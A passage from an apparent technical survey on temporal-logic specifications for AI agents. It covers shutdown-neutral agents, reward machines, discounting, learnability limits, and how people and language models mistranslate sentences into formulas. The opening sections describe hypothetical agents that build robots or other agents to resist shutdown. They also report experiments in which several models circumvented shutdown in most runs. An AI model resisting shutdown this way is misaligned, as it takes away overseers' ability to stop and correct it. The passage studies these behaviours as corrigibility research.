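*Corrigibility* describes another problem, managing the news, which Thornley acknowledges his agents also have. Suppose an agent has $2 and is about to learn whether it can earn another $3, and good and bad news are equally likely. After bad news, it will earn nothing more and shut down late. After good news, its overseers will probably shut it down early, and it earns the $3 only if they don't. The overall probabilities are 0.5 for bad news, 0.4 for good news with early shutdown and 0.1 for good news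 with late shutdown.

The agent can build a robot beforehand that will resist shutdown only after good news, which swaps the last two probabilities. The value of an early shutdown stays at $2, but the average value of a late shutdown rises from (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50 to (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 = $3.33. If the robot costs nothing, the neutral agent builds it.

Thornley expects that in practice the cost of the robot will stop the agent from building it. If the agent pays at the start, and each length has the same weight under Neutrality+, any price above about 42 cents is enough. Below that price the agent still builds the robot, but it won't pay extra to hide it, so people would have a chance to notice.

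The agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. A reply in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that POST alone doesn't guarantee against this. A POST agent will create such agents if doing so helps enough at every trajectory length. But exact copies would share its neutrality, and agents without that neutrality would take more work to make.

### Objections to the whole approach

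Thorstad argues that POST makes an agent give up too much. In the example grid, an agent with perfect neutrality and usefulness collects coins worth 3 on average, while one that always presses the button collects 4. If the distant coin were worth 1,000, the averages would be 501 and 1,000. He points out that longer histories are often better because an agent can do more good in them. He compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay taxes because they reason that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent that maximised the expected value of its coins would always choose the longer history, which is the preference they want to remove.

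Thorstad also doubts that the problem requires such a drastic solution. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog has one preference in general and another when it has been given an order. An AI agent might prefer to keep running in general, but prefer histories in which it receives a shutdown request and obeys it to histories in which it receives one and ignores it. A request is also evidence that the agent is about to do harm, since people who urgently want to stop it may know this.

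Conditional preferences of this kind are easy to write in the languages for ranking plans, but they have the same weakness as the formula about the button. In Thorstad's model, people make the request before the agent acts, so the model doesn't cover an agent that acts earlier to keep people from finding a reason to ask. Thorstad's definition of the problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests, so a designer would have to add that as a separate preference. He deliberately leaves out the matching rule against causing requests, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it.

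Experiments on existing models give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared.

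Much of the resistance may therefore have occurred because it was unclear whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown took priority. A designer can fix this by stating which comes first. Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one task in which nothing harmful was at stake. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test more tasks by inserting a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work, letting the agent check that the request is genuine, and observing whether it stops.

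## Turning a formula into a reward

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral about shutdown by designing rewards that favoured neutrality. Designers who want a learning agent to follow a temporal formula usually take the same approach, converting the formula into rewards that the agent learns to collect. Even if the formula is right, the conversion can change what the agent tries to do.

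Numbers are also useful when actions have uncertain results, because a policy can then lead to many different histories. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. If the goal is a formula, the natural measure of a policy is the probability that its history satisfies the formula. Standard learning algorithms instead maximise the expected value of

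r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each reward normally depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Researchers call this a Markov reward.

### Adding a memory

Suppose the patrol robot has to visit room A and later room C, and its state records only its position. If it goes from the dock to A, then B, then C, the last move completes the task. If it skips A and goes from the dock to B and then C, the same last move doesn't complete the task. A Markov reward for moving from B to C is the same in both histories.

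Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove dealt with this problem in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They let designers attach rewards to temporal formulas about the past, then turned the problem into an ordinary MDP by adding the relevant facts about the past to each state. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, which work like tracking automata but also give out the rewards. The patrol task needs a machine with three states:

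- u0: the robot has not visited A. When it enters A, the machine moves to u1.
- u1: the robot has visited A but has not been to C since. When it enters C, the machine gives a reward of 1 and moves to u2.
- u2: the task is complete. The machine stays here and gives no more rewards.

Here is the machine's run on history h1 from the patrol example:

| Move | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
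|---|---|---|---|
| dock to A | u0 | u1 | 0 |
| A to B | u1 | u1 | 0 |
| B to C | u1 | u2 | 1 |
| C to dock | u2 | u2 | 0 |

In h2, the robot visits C before A, so the machine ends in u1 and gives no reward. Trips to C after the task is complete also give no reward, which avoids the mistake of rewarding every visit.

The learning algorithm treats each combination of position and machine state as a single state. Four positions and three machine states give 12 combined states, and the reward is Markov again over these. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that this step preserves the value of every policy. The step also doesn't require knowing the MDP's probabilities, because a program can run the machine alongside the agent.

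### Rankings that no reward expresses

Suppose a caretaker robot passes two doors every evening and must leave exactly one of them open. Its state records which door it is at, but not what it did at the other. Let o₁ and s₁ be what opening and shutting the first door contribute to its total reward, and o₂ and s₂ the same for the second. The two acceptable policies earn o₁ + s₂ and s₁ + o₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn o₁ + o₂ and s₁ + s₂. Each pair adds up to the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

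Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that, for each definition, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or report that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express three kinds of policy ranking.

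A reward machine solves the problem with the doors by remembering the first choice and giving a reward if the second is different. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask when such a memory is enough. They start from preferences between probability distributions over finite histories. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), there is a utility function u whose expected value gives the same ranking. The reward for each step can then be the change in u it causes, and without discounting these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. In the patrol task, u rises from 0 to 1 when the robot enters C after A, which is when the machine gives its reward.

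In general, such a reward requires a complete memory of the history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom: adding the same step t to the front of two histories must multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, which depends only on t. The patrol task violates this axiom. A visit to B and a visit to C both have utility 0, but with a visit to A in front, their utilities are 0 and 1, and no factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1.

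Some rankings from earlier sections violate the first four axioms, so no reward can express them, however much the agent remembers. The robot bee's owner and Thornley's neutral agents leave some outcomes unranked, which violates completeness. Strict priority violates continuity. Suppose the hospital robot's designer ranks "ward quiet, parcels on time" first, "ward quiet, parcels late" second, and "ward disturbed, parcels on time" third. Continuity requires that some gamble between the first and third outcomes be exactly as good as the second. If the ward has strict priority, no such gamble exists, because any chance of disturbing the ward makes the gamble worse than the second outcome, and a gamble with no such chance is certain to give the first, which is better.

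### What discounting does to "eventually"

Even if a reward machine tracks a formula perfectly, the discounted total can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the formula is "eventually reach the goal", and the agent gets a reward of 1 when it arrives. A risky route succeeds in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails for good, while a safe route always succeeds but takes longer. With discount factor γ, arriving at step k is worth γᵏ⁻¹.

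| Route | Probability of arriving | Value with γ = 0.95 | Value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, 1 step | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Safe, 10 steps | 1 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Safe, 24 steps | 1 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent takes the risky route and fails one time in five, although the safe route satisfies the formula with certainty. A factor of 0.99 corrects this if the safe route has 10 steps, but not if it has 24. A factor of 0.999 works until the safe route has 225 steps. For any factor below 1, the agent will take the risky route if the safe route is long enough.

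The designer may want the agent to hurry, but the discount factor also determines exactly how much risk the agent will take to save time. At 0.95, arriving one step sooner is worth a 5% risk of never arriving. Someone who chose 0.95 because it is a common setting probably did not intend that tradeoff.

Without discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of reaching the goal, as the formula requires. But if the agent can always reach the goal later, waiting one more step never lowers the highest total reward it can still get, so an agent that chooses any action with the highest achievable total might wait forever.

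### Choosing a reward without knowing the odds

In the route example, a designer who knew the length of the safe route and the risk of the other route could choose a high enough discount factor. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually has to discover such facts. Alur and colleagues therefore consider a designer who knows the states, the actions and which states count as the goal, but not the transition probabilities. They describe a small environment where, whatever reward and discount factor the designer chooses, some transition probabilities make a policy best for the reward but not for "eventually reach the goal".

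The proof uses an agent with two options. Option 1 leads straight to the goal, and option 2 leads to a waiting room.

1. Suppose first that option 1 always succeeds and nobody ever leaves the waiting room. A correct reward must give option 1 a higher total, by some margin.
2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most half of that margin.
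3. Now suppose that the agent eventually leaves the waiting room for the goal, but almost certainly after step t. Option 2 now satisfies the formula with probability 1, but its expected reward is still lower than option 1's.
4. Finally, give option 1 a chance of failure so small that it keeps its lead in reward. The agent chooses option 1, although only option 2 is certain to reach the goal.

The argument holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history, so a better reward machine does not help. A similar proof works for "always" formulas.

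The agent can instead maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. For "eventually reach the goal", the machine gives 0 at each step before the agent arrives and 1 at each step afterwards. The long-run average is 1 if the agent ever arrives, however long it takes, and 0 if it never does, so the safe route always scores higher than the risky one.

Average reward fails for a goal such as "always eventually at the charger", which requires infinitely many visits. A robot that visits once every million steps satisfies the formula, but its average reward may be almost the same as if it never went. A gamble that will probably keep the robot at the charger permanently, but might keep it away forever, can have a higher average than the rare but certain visits. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the facts in this formula works in every environment. In 2021,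 they left open whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could do better.

Other methods discount only the steps that earn a reward, so waiting between rewards does not reduce the total. Suppose each visit to the charger earns 1 − γ, and the robot must choose between two chargers. The first works forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise never works. The second works at first but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking for good after each use, so it is certain to break eventually. The first satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0. But with γ = 0.99, the expected total reward is 0.90 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so the robot chooses the second. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the second total to 0.50, but if the chance of breaking is 1 in 10,000, that total is 0.91 again.

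Alur and colleagues describe several such methods with proofs that a setting close enough to 1 always gives the right policy. How close it has to be depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer does not know.

### How many attempts an agent needs

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show that replacing rewards with an algorithm that learns to satisfy the formula directly does not remove the difficulty. They require the algorithm to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. It must do so in every environment, after a number of observed steps polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

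They prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true. "Safe for the first two steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" is not, because the agent could still reach the goal later. "Always safe" is not finitary either.

The proof compares two environments. In each, the agent starts in a room with two buttons. One button leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in the room and can press again. The environments differ only in which button is which. An agent that knew the right button could press it until it arrived, so the best probability of success is 1. But until the agent has left the room at least once, it has no evidence about which button is right. Any policy's probabilities of success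 in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of observed steps,

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For a 10% chance of failure, the minimum is 16 steps if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The number of states and actions stays the same, so no bound based only on these numbers can be enough for every p. The researchers extend the result to other non-finitary formulas by relabeling the states in a larger version of the two environments. For finitary formulas, they add an automaton's state to the MDP and use an existing algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

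They also tested existing algorithms on two problems, including the one with the buttons. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed far more observed steps to find a nearly optimal policy in nine runs out of ten.

Alur and colleagues independently proved a weaker version of the theorem, that no step-by-step conversion of "always" formulas into discounted rewards can guarantee that every nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the formula. Their proof relies on the fact that a small error in the agent's estimate of a probability can turn the best policy for an "always" formula into one of the worst. For example, a robot that patrols a ledge with no risk of falling stays on it forever with probability 1. If the true risk is one in a million per round, that probability is 0, even though the robot will survive 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999. With discounted rewards,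 by contrast, a small enough change in the probabilities changes the expected total only slightly.

The simplest way around these results is to set a deadline. "Reach the goal within 10 steps" is finitary, and in the route example it favours the safe route. A deadline of 9 steps favours the risky route, so the designer still has to choose a number, but a deadline is easier to interpret than a discount factor. Yang and colleagues also suggest using knowledge of the environment. If the designer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, the case where p is one in a million can't arise. Another option is to accept an algorithm that reports how close to optimal its policy is, even though the answer may be "anywhere from perfect to useless".

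### Recent learning methods

Earlier methods proven to eventually find the best policy have been of limited practical use because, as Shao (2025) points out in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, they need too much data and leave it unclear how to choose their most important settings. Shao's method also has a proof of optimality, and it learned from less data than existing methods in tests on small simulated environments.

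One of its techniques, counterfactual imagining, works because the automaton only keeps a record and does not affect the world. If the patrol robot moves from B to C while its machine is in u0, it earns nothing, but a program can calculate that the same move would have earned 1 in u1. The agent can therefore learn about every machine state from one real move, but it cannot learn about a transition it has never seen. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers every learning algorithm, so without further assumptions, no proof of optimality for a non-finitary formula can include a general limit on the number of observations.

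The automaton's size can also be an obstacle, since it can be doubly exponential in the worst case. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, replace the automaton with a neural network called the predictor. It takes the history so far as input and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the formula later on. A second network, the actor, chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features. The predictor learns from partial histories, cut off at randomly chosen steps and labelled by whether the agent satisfied the formula at a later step.

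In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark, avoid a red one, avoid hitting another robot, and go to a yellow landmark at some point after entering an orange one. (The robot could satisfy the last rule by never entering the orange landmark.) It earned 1 point each time it newly satisfied the specification. Its average reward was 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that received the automaton. It also learned more slowly, because it had no automaton state or intermediate rewards. The researchers could recover the correct automaton state from the predictor's internal state more than 99% of the time.

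In a second experiment, the agent had to do errand a some number of times, n, and then do errand b the same number of times. No finite automaton can represent this task for unlimited n. On a 10 × 10 grid, with 400 steps per attempt, four of five training runs reached n = 9 and the fifth stopped at n = 1. The best competing method reached n = 2, using an automaton with 137 states that could count only to 15.

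Brozovich and colleagues avoid discounting by giving every attempt a fixed length. This removes the bias towards quick, risky routes. The experiments do not contradict the impossibility results, because any formula about a fixed number of steps is finitary. A robot that keeps visiting its landmarks for the 135 seconds of an attempt may still stop visiting them later.

The method's theoretical guarantee also requires that, in any given state of the world, different automaton states lead to clearly different probabilities of success. Suppose a robot has to visit rooms A and B, has visited one, and is halfway between them. If its chance of finishing is the same whichever room is left, the predicted probability does not show where it should go next. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem proves only that the predictor's features are sufficient for an optimal policy, not that training will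 find one.

The training method can also change the goal. To encourage the agent to build on rare successes, the researchers weight each history by e¹⁰ᴿ, where R is its reward. Without this strong weighting, the agent never got past n = 1 in the errand task. The weighting doesn't change which policy is best if R can only be 0 or 1, but if R is a count, an agent that maximised the average weight would prefer a 1 in 20,000 chance of scoring 2 (and otherwise 0) to a certain score of 1.

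## From sentence to formula: what people and language models get wrong

Planners and reward machines follow whatever formula the designer gives them. Most formulas begin as a sentence, such as "check the server room once the technician has left". People used to do all the translation from sentence to logic, and language models now do some of it. Both produce formulas that look right but mean something different from the sentence.

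### How often people get it wrong

Two researchers at Brown University once heard a roboticist open a talk with a short introduction to LTL that contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which knew some LTL, noticed it. The two researchers and two colleagues then began to study how people misunderstand the logic, and Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) published the study as *Little Tricky Logic*.

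The study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a logic course answered questions and made up new ones for each other, which showed the researchers where people disagreed. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers (mostly in formal methods or verification) and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants judged whether formulas were true of given histories, described formulas in English, and wrote formulas for English sentences.

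Writing formulas was the hardest task. The two groups of students got 47% of their formulas wrong, and the researchers 28%. When they described formulas in English, the students got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers 15%. The questions were about a panel with three coloured lights or a toy locomotive, which are much simpler than a real robot's task. But the participants had no software for testing what their formulas meant, and a designer normally would have some.

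Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) extended the work to finite histories in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. They tested two classes at a British university that had studied LTLf, researchers at a symposium on finite-history logics, and American students new to temporal logic. The American students answered questions only about infinite histories. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

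| Group | Judging a history | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 British students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium researchers | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, before a lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The researchers' results look worse than the British students', but 18 of the 24 researchers finished the survey during a conference, ten of them within a 15-minute slot, and each researcher received a random selection of the questions. The beginners' second test was also harder than their first. But the order of difficulty was the same in every group, and writing a formula is the task a designer cannot avoid.

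### The same mistakes again and again

Many of the errors involve "until". Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who spoke aloud thought that "red until blue" could be true even if the blue light never came on. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), uses the example "not cookie until homework-done" to show why this mistake is tempting. A child who eats no cookie and does no homework has obeyed the rule as most parents would mean it, but the formula is false. Other people think the red light has to go off when the blue one comes on, but the formula allows both to be on together.

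The next table gives some typical errors in writing formulas. The first formula illustrates the most common type of error in the 2022 study, a missing "always", and the others are participants' answers from the later study. Each history in the last column lists the state of the light at successive instants.

| Sentence | Wrong formula | A history it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, it is off at the next instant and on again at the one after | if red then next (not red and next red) | off, red, red, red: the formula is true because it only checks the first instant |
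| Red is on exactly once | eventually (red and next always not red) | red, off, red, off: the formula is true because of the second red |
| Red is never on three times in a row | always not next next next red | red, red, red, off: the formula is true because it only forbids red from the fourth instant on |
| Blue is on, then off, and keeps alternating | always (blue and next not blue) | blue, off, blue, off: the formula is false because it requires blue at every instant |
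| Green is on for a while or not at all, then off for good | (always green) until (always not green) | green, off, off: the formula is false because "always green" looks all the way to the end |

The second of these mistakes is particularly persistent. In the first study, 12 students in one round, three in another and two formal-methods researchers made it, as did 14 people in the later study. They seem to read "eventually" as meaning the first time the red light comes on, but the formula is satisfied if at least one red instant is followed only by darkness. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

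Another common wrong answer, "(always red) until (not red)", is true of exactly the histories that begin with the red light off. If the light is off at the start, the second part is true immediately, so the first part need not hold. Greenman and colleagues, who catalogue these errors, mistakenly say that no history satisfies the formula.

Some mistakes come from the words a language uses for its operators. Electrum, which adds LTL to the modelling language Alloy, used "after" to mean "next". A student who wanted the red light to blink wrote "always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)", which reads almost like ordinary English. The software silently inserted an "and" before each "after", so the formula required the light to be on and off at once. The board that oversees Alloy has since agreed that only a line break will stand for "and", so the student's text will produce an error.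 The researchers also renamed the operator "next_state" in their course, which seems to have helped, judging by their data.

### Approving unsafe rules

A designer also has to judge whether a finished set of formulas is good enough. This requires considering every history the formulas allow, since a planner may choose any of them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this skill in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. Signal temporal logic (STL) is related to LTL and handles continuous quantities and explicit time limits, such as "stay two metres from the wall for the next ten seconds".

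The 62 participants included members of the public and people from formal-methods research groups. Each saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag, with rules for the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag without running into the red players, who stood still. For each position, participants chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the rules wins, no plan obeys them, or some plan obeys them and loses.

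Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets in the experiment were valid, so someone who always answered "every plan wins" could have expected to score 50%. Participants did well on valid rules, but when the rules allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a designer, this is the worse way to be biased, because it lets a bad formula through.

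Each participant saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 people who reported it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* and found signs of the same bias, with people having more trouble with histories that violated a formula than with those that satisfied it.

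The participants had little practice at the task and little to lose from a mistake, so the figures don't predict the performance of trained engineers. But engineers often claim without evidence that people can easily understand temporal formulas. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims, and none had tested them on anyone but its own authors. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning with and without feedback. Accuracy was 65% overall, and neither version differed significantly from the condition without active learning.

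### When the history ends

A formula that is correct for infinite histories can be wrong when a designer reuses it for finite ones. Tumova and colleagues, who define LTL over infinite sequences, recommend "always eventually φ" for periodic surveillance because it requires φ to be true infinitely often. On a finite history, "eventually φ" must hold even in the last state, and since no state follows, φ must be true there. If φ is true in the last state, "eventually φ" also holds in every earlier state. The formula therefore means only that φ is true in the last state.

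On a finite history, "always eventually φ" and "eventually always φ" both mean that φ holds in the final state. On an infinite history, they differ. A robot that alternates between two rooms forever satisfies "always eventually" for both rooms and "eventually always" for neither. Several students in Greenman and colleagues' later study applied the finite-history meaning to infinite histories. Asked for an infinite-history formula meaning "green is on in the final state", they wrote "eventually always green", although an infinite history has no final state.

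Tumova and colleagues' surveillance robot has to visit the kitchen and recharge periodically, which is a sensible specification for an endless patrol. In a planner for finite histories, the same specification means that the robot must finish in the kitchen and at the charger at the same time. The charger is in the lab, so the planner would report that no plan exists. If the designer had asked only for periodic visits to the kitchen, the planner would have found a plan, but a single visit at the end would have satisfied the specification.

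*Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) gives a similar example with two events. Applied to the patrol robot, the formula requires that the robot visit A at least once, that every visit to A be followed by a later visit to B, and that every visit to B be followed by a later visit to A. A robot that never stops can satisfy this by going back and forth, but no finite history can, because the last visit in a finite history would need another after it.

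The operator "next" also causes problems at the end of a finite history. As the patrol example showed, "always (if at(C) then next at(dock))" is false if the robot finishes in C. The effect is more drastic in the rule for a blinking light, "always (if red then next (not red and next red))". Every red instant requires another one two steps later, so on a finite history the formula is true only if the light never comes on, which satisfies it vacuously. A planner following this rule would therefore keep a warning beacon off instead of making it blink. In the later study, seven answers described this formula as if the light could come on in a finite history. Using weak next in both places fixes the formula, because the history can then end in the middle of a blink.

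Programmers often avoid the difference by turning a finite history into an infinite one. One common method, which Bauer and Haslum study in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, is to repeat the last state forever. This preserves all the equivalences of ordinary LTL, including the one between "not next φ" and "next not φ". That equivalence fails in LTLf, because at the last instant "not next φ" is true and "next not φ" is false.

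De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali look at another method, which extends each finite history with an event called "end" that repeats forever and makes every other fact false. They call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if it has the same truth value on each finite history and on its extended version, and they show how a program can check this. "Always eventually at(dock)" fails the check. It is true on a patrol that finishes at the dock but false on the extended version, because at(dock) is false at every step after the patrol ends.

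They applied the check to 18 standard patterns from Declare, a language for describing business processes, and all but one passed. The exception is supposed to mean that task b never comes immediately after task a. Over finite histories, it also prevents a from being the last task, which no earlier description of the pattern had mentioned. The paper's formula for this pattern also mistakenly uses "if and only if" where the argument needs "if … then". As printed, it would require b immediately after every task other than a.

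### Output that parses and output that is right

To turn a sentence into a temporal formula, a translator has to match its words to fluents, work out the order and timing it describes, and express the result with the logic's operators. To write a planning file, the translator also has to list the objects and every relevant fact about the initial state. Early tools made this easier by restricting the input. Tumova and colleagues mention LTLMoP, which accepts robot goals in structured English, and a graphical interface for drawing missions. Fuggitti and Chakraborti's Python package NL2LTL accepts more ordinary language, as does Cosler and colleagues' interactive system nl2spec, which uses language models to interpret it.

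A program can check some properties of the output automatically. Suppose the sentence is "visit room A, then room B", and a translator produces one of these formulas for the patrol robot:

| Output | Does it parse? | Can any plan satisfy it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually (at(A) and eventually at(B) | no | – | nothing, because a bracket is missing |
| eventually (at(A) and at(B)) | yes | no | the robot is in both rooms at once |
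| eventually at(A) and eventually at(B) | yes | yes | both visits, in any order |
| eventually (at(A) and eventually at(B)) | yes | yes | a visit to B after one to A, and perhaps another before it |
| (not at(B) until at(A)) and eventually at(B) | yes | yes | both visits, with no visit to B before A |

A parser rejects the first formula, and running a planner reveals the error in the second. The third passes both tests but is still wrong. Either of the last two could be right, depending on whether the person minds if the robot looks into B on the way to A. No program can determine that from the sentence alone. Greenman and colleagues ran into this problem in their survey, where some people interpreted "Blue will turn on" as a change from off to on, while the researchers had meant that blue would be on now or later. They labelled such answers reasonable variants.

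In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) deliberately collected ambiguous sentences. "Every agent can prevent a breach" may mean that each agent can prevent some breach or other, or that all of them can prevent one particular breach. When both readings are acceptable, the test set includes a formula for each. A user who means only one would still be unhappy with the other.

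### How accurate language models are

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. It describes a general pattern in which models nearly always produce valid syntax but much less often produce the correct content. If a file with the wrong meaning parses and leads to a plan, no error message alerts the user, and everything appears to have worked.

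Aruta and colleagues got much better results, but on a different task. They translated single sentences into ATL\*, a logic that extends LTL's operators with statements about what a group of agents can achieve whatever the others do. Two experts wrote 1,100 examples by hand, and three annotators reviewed them. On examples held back from training, the best small model the researchers trained for the task scored 0.84 for correct meaning. The best large commercial model, given only a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.86, and the difference was not statistically significant.

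The two sets of figures measure different things, since a planning file contains many facts and one wrong fact can change the problem. But the chance of translating every sentence correctly also falls as a designer needs more of them. If a specification has ten sentences, each with an 86% chance of being translated correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22%.

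The scores also depend on how the answers are marked. Greenman and colleagues marked formulas in Electrum, where a program could check whether each was logically equivalent to the expected answer. Aruta and colleagues used language models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. The verdicts of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, matched the experts' best. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable judges because they often rejected answers that expressed the right meaning in a different way, sometimes their own. The 0.84 and 0.86 come from Llama-3.3-70B, and a stricter judge would have given the same formulas lower scores.

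### Checking a translation

The person who wrote the sentence knows what it was supposed to mean but may not be able to read the formula. Several kinds of check are meant to help compare the formula with the intended meaning. The mistaken formula for "red is on exactly once", which was "eventually (red and next always not red)", passes the automatic tests because it parses and many histories satisfy it.

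One way to check the formula is to translate it back into English, as "at some point the red light is on, and from the next instant it stays off". This is accurate, but a person who wanted the light to come on exactly once could easily approve it. Back-translation works best for gross errors, such as a wrong room or a missing "not". It can also hide an error when the translation is as ambiguous as the original sentence. For example, "No cookie until the homework is done" sounds the same whether or not the homework has to be done. Another reason for caution is that participants in an experiment by Siu and colleagues were no more accurate with English text than with formulas.

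A program can instead show example histories that the formula accepts or rejects. The person then only has to judge whether each one fits what they wanted, which requires no logic. Judging single histories was also the task that people in the 2024 study did best, even when they had to compare them with a formula. But the choice of examples matters, because the faulty formula accepts "red, off" and "off, red, off", which both look fine. The person can see the error only if the program also shows "red, red, off", which the formula accepts, or "off, red", which it rejects because no instant follows the red one.

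*STL Debugger* is a tool of this kind. A user writes a formula, inspects examples of what it means, and revises it until it matches what they intended. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used the tool to turn dangerous driving situations from an international standard into formulas. The paper reports that it helped even people with a background in logic, though this is based on the team's own experience, not a controlled test.

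Comparing several translations can supply better examples. A program can ask the language model for the same translation several times and test whether the results are logically equivalent. If two formulas φ and ψ are not equivalent, the program can find a history that satisfies "φ and not ψ" or "ψ and not φ". This problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself, but it is usually manageable for short formulas. Suppose the model's second attempt is "not red until (red and weak next always not red)", which is correct. The program would find "red, red, off" and ask the user whether that history is acceptable, to decide between the two formulas.

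This fits Siu and colleagues' recommendation to let people choose between several specifications instead of asking whether one is valid, to reduce the effect of the bias towards approval. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, all its translations agree and the program has nothing to ask about. That might well happen with a misreading as common among people as this one.

*ClarifySTL* (2026) applies a related idea before the formula exists, using a language-model agent that talks with the user to clarify the requirements. A question such as "may the robot look into B first?" can resolve an ambiguity that comparing formulas would not, but only if the agent notices the ambiguity.

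Tumova and colleagues also mention recent work on translation with guarantees of correctness. One standard way to get a statistical guarantee is conformal prediction. Suppose a designer has 99 sentences with known correct formulas. The steps are:

1. For each sentence, ask the model for 20 translations and record what share of them is equivalent to the correct formula.
2. Find the highest threshold that at least 90 of the 99 shares reach. Say it is 30%.
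3. For a new sentence, again ask for 20 translations, and keep every formula that makes up at least 30% of them.

If the new sentence comes from the same source as the other 99, the correct formula is among those kept with probability at least 90%. If the program keeps one formula, the robot can use it, and if it keeps two or three, a person chooses. If there are ten or more of the 99 sentences for which the model never produces the correct formula, the threshold falls to zero and the method cannot exclude any formula.

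The guarantee is an average over sentences. It doesn't hold for a user who phrases things differently from the people who supplied the test set, and it inherits any errors in the formulas the designer took to be correct. If a specification has ten sentences, each with a 90% guarantee, and errors are independent, there is only a 35% chance that the right formula is available for all ten. To get 90% for the whole specification, a designer could require 99% for each sentence, but the program would then keep more formulas and ask more questions.

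### Temporal rules for language-model agents

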